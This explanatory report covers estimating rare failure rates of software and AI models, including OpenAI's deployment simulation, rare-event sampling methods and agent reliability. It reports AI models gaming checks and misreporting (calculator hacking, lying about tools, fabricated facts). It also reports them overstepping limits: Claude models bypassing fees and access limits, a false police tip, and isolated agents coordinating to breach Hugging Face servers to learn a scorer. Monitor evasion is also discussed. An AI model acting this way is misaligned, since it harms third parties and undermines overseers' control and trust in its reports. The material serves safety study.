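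Finally, testers can miss failures. If they catch only a share $q$ of them, the bound after a run with no observed failures is $3/(qn)$ instead of $3/n$, so missing half the failures doubles it. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Uncorrected police data therefore make human drivers look safer than they are, and driverless cars worse by comparison. Butler and Finelli also observe that deciding whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than running the program, so checking can be the slowest part of a test.

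Over-reporting has the opposite effect. Companies had to tell the US government about nearly any contact involving a driverless car. Teoh and colleagues reviewed 736 crashes and judged that people would not have reported 78 percent of them. Comparing the raw count with police records would have made the cars look several times worse than they were.

### Getting by with less testing

Earlier experience can stand in for some of the tests. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence can count as $b$ additional failure-free hours, and the 95 percent bound becomes

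$$\frac{3}{b+t_0}.$$

If an earlier version ran for two million hours without a failure and the new one is just like it, one million more hours are enough for a bound of one in a million per hour. But it is hard to decide how much the old hours should count, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. In one of their examples, engineers want even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. By the formula above, the other 999,000 hours would have to come from prior belief.

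A developer's past successes are only limited evidence that its next system will succeed. If all $n$ systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in a row, the eleventh system still has about an 8 percent chance of missing its target. A series of small, well-understood changes, each followed by a long period of use, gives stronger evidence. But this assumes that improving one part of a system doesn't make another part worse, which is hard to be sure of in complex software.

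Near misses and minor accidents provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Among the human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues, about one crash in 184 was fatal. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles gives an estimate of 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about a third of the human rate.

This adds the assumption that driverless crashes are as likely to be fatal as human ones. Waymo's figures suggest they may be less likely to be fatal, since serious injuries fell further than injuries overall, which would make 0.7 too high. It would be too low if the software had a rare fault that caused deadly crashes but hardly any minor ones. Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.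 These simulations cover mistakes that people make, so they can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

Staged deployment moves much of the testing into ordinary use. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

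Without other evidence, such a programme would have to grow slowly because of the even-odds result. After a clean stage of any length, a second stage of the same length has a 50 percent chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance to about 9 percent, the next stage can be only a tenth as long as all the driving so far. Staging also works only if the early locations resemble the later ones and the operator stops when something goes wrong. Most importantly, people must be able to tolerate the first failure, so staging is of limited use where a single failure would be catastrophic.

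## Can accident rates of language models be predicted before release?

Developers can often predict the rate of fairly common misbehaviour to within a factor of two, but they can't yet do the same for very rare failures. Unlike the engineers who tested flight software, they have a detailed record of how people used the previous version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, in which OpenAI runs a new model on real conversations that people had with an older one and counts how often the new model misbehaves.

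### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the method in five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old reply.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
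3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, counts how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

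The result is an average-case estimate that uses recent traffic in place of the natural distribution $D$. It covers one reply per conversation, because simulating longer exchanges brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let the company use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve content the model shouldn't produce, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, for example falsely claiming to have finished a task.

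The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, although the team made some of them after release.

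### How accurate were the forecasts?

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
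| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half between releases, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in 7 of 13.

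Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. On the score they had registered in advance, the simulation did no better overall than this simpler method. It came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't. The overall comparison is fairer because a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change. The simulation is useful mainly as a warning that the rate of some behaviour may change.

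The method's best find and worst miss both involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had carried out a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later ran an automated audit on a simulated release and found that it would have caught the behaviour in time. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the period, so there was only one such case to test the audit on. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI warns that tail errors can be roughly ten times larger than the typical error, and that even occasional errors of this size make it hard to trust a predicted jump.

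Forecasts can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users write different things to the new model. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own users, so that any remaining error came from the simulation. To measure the effect of different messages, they compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to messages people had sent to GPT-5.2. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the problem was their software for generating replies, which differed from the version in the live product, and they have since fixed it.

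Users' behaviour still matters, because a single model's rates change over time. For a typical model behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. Using only the most recent conversations would probably improve predictions.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, 200,000 replies with no failures would support an upper bound of only one in 67,000. The search for unknown misbehaviour can detect only more common failures. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, which rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000, assuming the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times.

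Outsiders can use the method too, with some loss of accuracy. The researchers repeated the predictions using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with much older models from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in about 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

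### Hiding the test, and simulating agents

Replayed conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than standard tests do. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. For standard tests the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. The model's written reasoning included speculation about who might be checking its work in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of replayed ones, but in 76 percent of tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. These results cover only the clues that GPT-5.2 could detect, and a more capable model might find others.

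Agents are harder to replay because their actions change the systems they work on. An untested agent with access to live systems could delete files or leak data, causing the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. It took about 120,000 coding sessions between its employees and GPT-5.4, and simulated the same work with GPT-5.5. The model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network connections.

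A separate model then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. The simulation fooled it 11.6 percent of the time without the extra material and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour nearly matched the real ones. That comparison shows that the simulated tools are realistic, but it doesn't test how well the method forecasts a new agent's behaviour.

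### Estimating rarer failures

Researchers measure the rate of a one-in-a-million failure without millions of trials by making the failure more common in a controlled way, then correcting the estimate for the increase.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, and draw replies from this unsafe version. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer with probability one in ten and the original with probability one in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. For $k$ sampled replies $y_i$, the estimate is

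$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability of writing the reply, $q$ is the unsafe version's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the model's weights and a grader that recognises harm. Above all, the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, a sample of ordinary size will miss it.

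The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each harmful request. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent with the worst rewording. A rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same question differently.

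To get from single requests to a whole population, they ask how bad the worst of $n$ new requests will be. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with new requests in place of new attempts. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30 percent of their rewordings and predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent well. But they split the set at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both parts, which made the test easier than predicting the worst cases among new questions. The formula also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the test set, which would not be true of an attacker's requests.

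Physicists have long had to study events too rare to wait for, such as a molecule changing shape. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied their methods to a tiny model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Their program starts from a finished story, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. After many repetitions, the stories follow a tilted distribution,

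$$p_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y),$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the difficulty score of story $y$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. Because the researchers know the tilt exactly, they can combine runs at different strengths and remove it.

With about as much generated text as 4 million ordinary samples, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those samples could show. It also found strange failures, such as a story that repeats the syllable "ru" more than fifty times. The estimates depend on running the program long enough to sample every important kind of difficult text. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly their full value, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. The method also works best with a score that rises gradually as the text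 gets closer to failure. For a failure that is either present or absent, researchers would need a graded substitute to guide the program.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every word from the original model. Their program writes many replies side by side. At intervals it pauses and uses the model's internal activity to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies replies in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. Each group keeps its total weight, so if a group with 1 percent of the weight ends up with 25 replies, each counts for 0.04 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that for a fixed prompt the estimate is right on average, however the program forms the groups. But poorly chosen groups make the estimate noisier, and a noisy estimate of a rare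 event may be zero in most runs and far too high in a few.

These methods reweight observed failures. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri instead extrapolate from models that fail more often. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They mixed the two models' scores for each next word to create a series of models between them, from $\alpha = 0$ (the altered copy) to $\alpha = 1$ (the original). Once the rate of harmful answers is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. If a mixture gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time at 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, extending the line gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the original.

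They tested this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, trying to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and better than importance sampling. The test measured how well the method separated the two groups of requests, which is easier than estimating the exact rates. The method also relies on the line staying straight beyond the observed data, which Pernice and Aranguri say may not happen in other settings.

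None of these methods fully replaces a sample of real traffic. Eshra and colleagues vary the prompts as well, and their method needs only ordinary access to the model. They break a rare event into steps of increasing severity and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For example, six steps with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate the probability of extreme responses to their artificial prompts. They applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

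### How reliable are agents?

Users can't tell from a failure rate whether an agent that completed a task today will complete it again tomorrow. Two agents might each fail on 20 percent of tries, one always at the same tasks and the other at random. People can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when instructions are reworded, data formats change or tools break. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026,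 running each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks.

The Princeton team's score for consistent outcomes is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36. Because consistent failure also scores well, the measure needs to be read alongside accuracy. On the team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7 percent of tasks and scores 0.80 on this measure, while the most accurate completes 80.0 percent and scores 0.85.

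The main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over 24 months. Overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 across the agents on the tracker, partly because most agents already scored near the maximum for coping with broken tools and had little room to improve. The difference between reliability and accuracy is smaller when both are measured by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent's shortfall in reliability is 58 percent smaller than the least reliable agent's, and its share of failed tasks is 70 percent lower.

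Newer models estimate their overall success rate more accurately, but they are not reliably better at identifying which tasks they failed. When one success is compared with one failure, the chance that the most accurate agent was more confident about the success is 54 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Many agents also do worse when an instruction is rephrased, which is consistent with what Angell and colleagues found for harmful requests.

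The tracker now includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on the general assistant tasks. The team also corrected its consistency formula, which had given zero to any task without a unanimous result, and blocked several ways for agents to look up the answers. It had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

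Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have a good average. They found that serious violations were rare in recent models and that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. The study used too few tasks to put a useful bound on the rate of rare catastrophes, and it excludes deliberate attacks.

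### What the forecasts leave out

OpenAI presents deployment simulation as an addition to other safety tests. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, much as in importance sampling. Rare failures would then take fewer simulated conversations to find, but only if some past conversation can trigger them. People may ask a more capable model, or one with a new tool, for things that nobody asked of its predecessor.

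The counts also depend on the model's visible reasoning, which the grader uses to identify some kinds of dishonesty. For instance, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model had grounds to think it was false. If future models reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions, the measured rate could fall without any change in behaviour.

Past traffic also can't substitute for an attacker's prompts. For rare and severe failures, OpenAI still relies on red teaming, adversarial tests and targeted analysis of tail risks.

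## Can a capable AI agent find the worst case without meaning harm?

A capable agent can find the worst case without meaning harm if it looks for the plan that scores best and that plan happens to be a harmful shortcut. Developers want agents to search, since a useful agent tries another approach when the first fails. But search is a form of selection, so it can find failures that would almost never occur by chance. Replaying old conversations may not reveal these failures, because the agent's search can produce them even when users ask for exactly what they asked for last year.

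Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the plans an agent could consider is a harmful shortcut, such as copying private data to save a step. An agent that picks a plan at random takes a shortcut 0.1 percent of the time, however many plans there are. An agent that compares plans and keeps the best one takes a shortcut whenever it finds one. It has about a 1 percent chance of finding one if it examines 10 plans and about a 63 percent chance if it examines 1,000, and it is nearly certain to find one if it examines 10,000.

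This depends on the shortcut scoring best. If it scored in the middle, a longer search would make the agent less likely to choose it, because the agent would usually find something better. Harmful plans often score well, though, because the safe way to do a task tends to have extra steps, such as asking permission or paying a fee.

### Why the highest score can mislead

Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, gives a purely statistical version of the argument. A random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003 percent chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly exceeds it. Garrabrant stresses that any optimisation has this effect, whether or not it is adversarial.

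Tiny errors in the target also matter when search is strong. For example, a search might draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner comes from the upper half of the range 51 percent of the time. With 10,000, it practically always does, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the target is 0.501 instead, the winner from 10,000 numbers practically always comes from the lower half. A tester who tried both targets with ten numbers would hardly notice a difference. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimisation requires a mathematician's precision, but considers certainty that an AI system will be safe an impossibly high standard.

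Even a scoring rule that is right on average can mislead when it is used to choose the highest-scoring option. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) study people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. An option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With 1,000 such options, the highest estimate would average about 3.2.

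Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the usual value of options of that kind. If true values and errors vary by the same amount, the correction halves the distance between the estimate and that usual value. This removes the disappointment, but if every estimate shrinks by the same proportion, their order stays the same and the agent still picks the same plan.

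The more general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it and credits them to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). The table applies them to a coding agent that is scored on the share of tests its program passes, while the user wants working software.

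| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score tracks the goal imperfectly | The top program owes part of its score to which tests the user happened to write |
| Extremal | The score tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes | A program with a perfect score contains only memorised answers |
| Causal | The score and the goal usually go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | The agent deletes the failing tests |
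| Adversarial | Someone with other aims games the score | A contractor paid by the test ignores everything the tests don't cover |

Only the adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts a case from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed.

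The regressional variant is the optimizer's curse again, and *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest to overcome, using Bayesian methods. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. An agent that examined a hundred plans per task during testing may never have reached the range where its score stops tracking the goal.

The damage this does depends on how wrong the score can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Suppose a scoring rule misjudges most plans by a point or two but overrates one plan in a thousand by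 a hundred points. A search over ten plans will rarely include an overrated one, but a search over several thousand will nearly always find one and choose it.

### Two cases from 2026

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic described actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

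Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip through a police department's web form. The model had been asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved killing. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

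The other case was far more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

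ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon worked out the answers, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so, as METR understands it, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

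The agents also shared what they found. About 20 percent of those on the message board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and that figure then rose to over 90 percent. When hundreds of agents pool their discoveries, only one has to find the shortcut for the others to use it, so they can't be treated as hundreds of independent trials.

METR's finding about motive is plausible but not certain. It is based largely on the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. Most of these reviewers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which could make the motives look more innocent than they were.

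### Accident, misalignment or something between?

The police tip is the closest of these cases to an accident. The model faced no obstacle and had no obvious reward for misleading anyone. An agent that visits enough random pages will eventually reach one where an invented message could do harm. But the model made up a sighting, so whether this counts as an accident depends on whether it recognised that real police would read it. Getting around a fee is closer to misalignment, since the fee shows that the owner doesn't want visitors to take the data for free.

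People have described the Hugging Face attack both as an accident and as misalignment. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it under a headline that called it accidental, and suspected that the key factor was training that rewards a model for checkable results. METR (2025) had earlier classed cheating in its own tests as misalignment, because the models were aware that users didn't want it and cheated anyway. The agents in the July attack also recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, so it was misalignment if the term means knowingly acting against what the developer intended.

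It still differed from an attack by someone who wanted to hurt Hugging Face, because the harm was a means to a passing score. An agent had little reason to continue once the harm stopped helping. One agent that had directed much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

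Anthropic changed its view of a similar set of cases. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet access. In July, the company said these were closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributed them to two forms of misalignment. One was "recklessness", meaning that the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. The paper found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

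The models differed in what they seemed to know. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its behaviour looks like a reckless mistake. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to explain as a mistake. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, but making the simulation less believable hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

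"Something between" is therefore a fair description of most of these cases. The agents didn't seek harm, but they disregarded signs that they should stop. The lack of malice is only partly reassuring to someone designing a barrier. An agent trying to get a passing score will leave alone any system that can't help it, but it may test a barrier between itself and that score as persistently as an attacker would.

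### Would a better model avoid the shortcut?

A more capable model may be better at recognising harmful plans, and could then reject them. Suppose the agent that examines 1,000 plans recognises 90 percent of harmful shortcuts. Its chance of accepting one falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, or to about 1 percent if it recognises 99 percent of them. But if the agent examines ten times as many plans, the share of harmful shortcuts it misses has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

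Some evidence suggests that newer models do better. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. If each run were a series of independent chances to go wrong, runs four or five times as long would raise the newer models' rate to about 80 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might do better in a real one.

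Recognition is also weakest against the plans that matter most, because an agent that discards every plan it recognises as harmful is left with the harmless ones and those whose harm it missed. Biased reasoning makes this worse, because it can lead a model to approve a plan that its own check should have caught. It can also mislead other checks. Anthropic found that a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

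Developers can also penalise shortcuts in training. If a shortcut earns 100 points and an honest solution earns 90, a 40-point penalty for getting caught makes the honest solution score higher on average only if trainers catch the shortcut more than a quarter of the time. A model may also learn to avoid only the shortcuts that trainers catch, if it can distinguish them from the rest.

Anthropic reports that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. A developer can't train persistence away without making the agent less useful.

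### How obstacles change the accident rate

Capability can also make an agent safer by helping it find an honest solution first. Suppose an agent stops at the first plan that scores well, and 1 in 100 of the plans it considers is an honest solution while 1 in 1,000 is a harmful shortcut. It will find a shortcut first 1 time in 11, or about 9 percent of the time. If 1 in 10 of a more capable agent's plans were honest solutions and shortcuts stayed at 1 in 1,000, it would find a shortcut first only about 1 percent of the time.

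If the task has no honest solution, however, an agent that searches long enough will always end up at the shortcut. A broken tool, a missing permission or an impossible request can leave a task without an honest solution, even when what users ask for hasn't changed. A more capable agent may also find shortcuts that its predecessor couldn't, and it can search for longer before giving up. Whether capability raises or lowers the accident rate therefore depends on which grows faster, the agent's ability to find honest solutions or its ability to find harmful ones.

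How often a model behaves this way depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found only the four incidents at that level of severity, or about one per 120 million. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. In the recreated exercise, which had no permitted solution, the rate was between 30 and 80 percent.

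An agent's accident rate should be reported with the test conditions: how long the agent could search, which tools it had, and how often it got stuck. Testers can vary these conditions, for instance by giving agents ten times the usual search budget or including tasks that have no solution. Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

Developers can also remove the shortcut, which works however long the agent searches. If they only make it ten times rarer, an agent can still find it by searching about ten times as long. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

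## Do the misalignment failures of current models look random or targeted?

Current models show both random and targeted failures. On hard questions and long tasks, many of their mistakes change from one run to the next. Their cheating is less random and tends to occur where it earns a passing score. So far, there is little evidence that either kind of failure serves a lasting goal of the model's own.

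How far an average failure rate can be trusted depends on whether failures are random or targeted. Suppose a coding agent introduces a security flaw in 1 percent of its changes, or about ten flaws in 1,000 changes, and five of those changes affect the software that monitors the agent. If the flaws are random, there is only about a 5 percent chance that at least one of the five changes contains a flaw. An agent trying to escape monitoring could put a flaw in all five and still have a failure rate of 1 percent.

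Failures can also be systematic without serving any goal. An agent might mishandle leap years every time because of a gap in its training. These failures would damage the monitoring software only if that software happened to depend on dates.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less well a single goal explains its behaviour. The evidence came from a small survey in which some researchers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and noted that the researchers disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have found it harder to recognise what intelligent creatures were trying to do.

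*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) tested models directly rather than relying on opinions. It covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, which were leading models in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the best. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing 500 problems in real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The study generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and measured how consistently the errors repeated.

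They split error into two parts. Squared bias measures how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between runs. For a software test that a model fails with probability $p$, the split is

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Error incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. For the multiple-choice questions, the team used a similar split based on the probability the model gave each answer.

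Two models with the same 20 percent error rate can have very different values:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always fails the same fifth of questions | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails every question a fifth of the time | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The first model has a squared bias of 1 on a fifth of the questions and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.20. The second has a squared bias of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ on every question. Its error incoherence is less than 1 because even random failures pull its average result away from a perfect score.

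The two models need different remedies. If a user runs each question five times and takes the majority result, the second model's error rate falls from 20 to about 6 percent, while the first model's stays at 20 percent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and bias didn't change. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent can't always undo an action and try again.

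### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

In every setting they measured, error incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which was their most consistent finding. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared different runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had much higher error incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

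That doesn't mean long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model that gets confused may both reason for longer and give more varied answers. Instructing models to reason for longer improved their accuracy, and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

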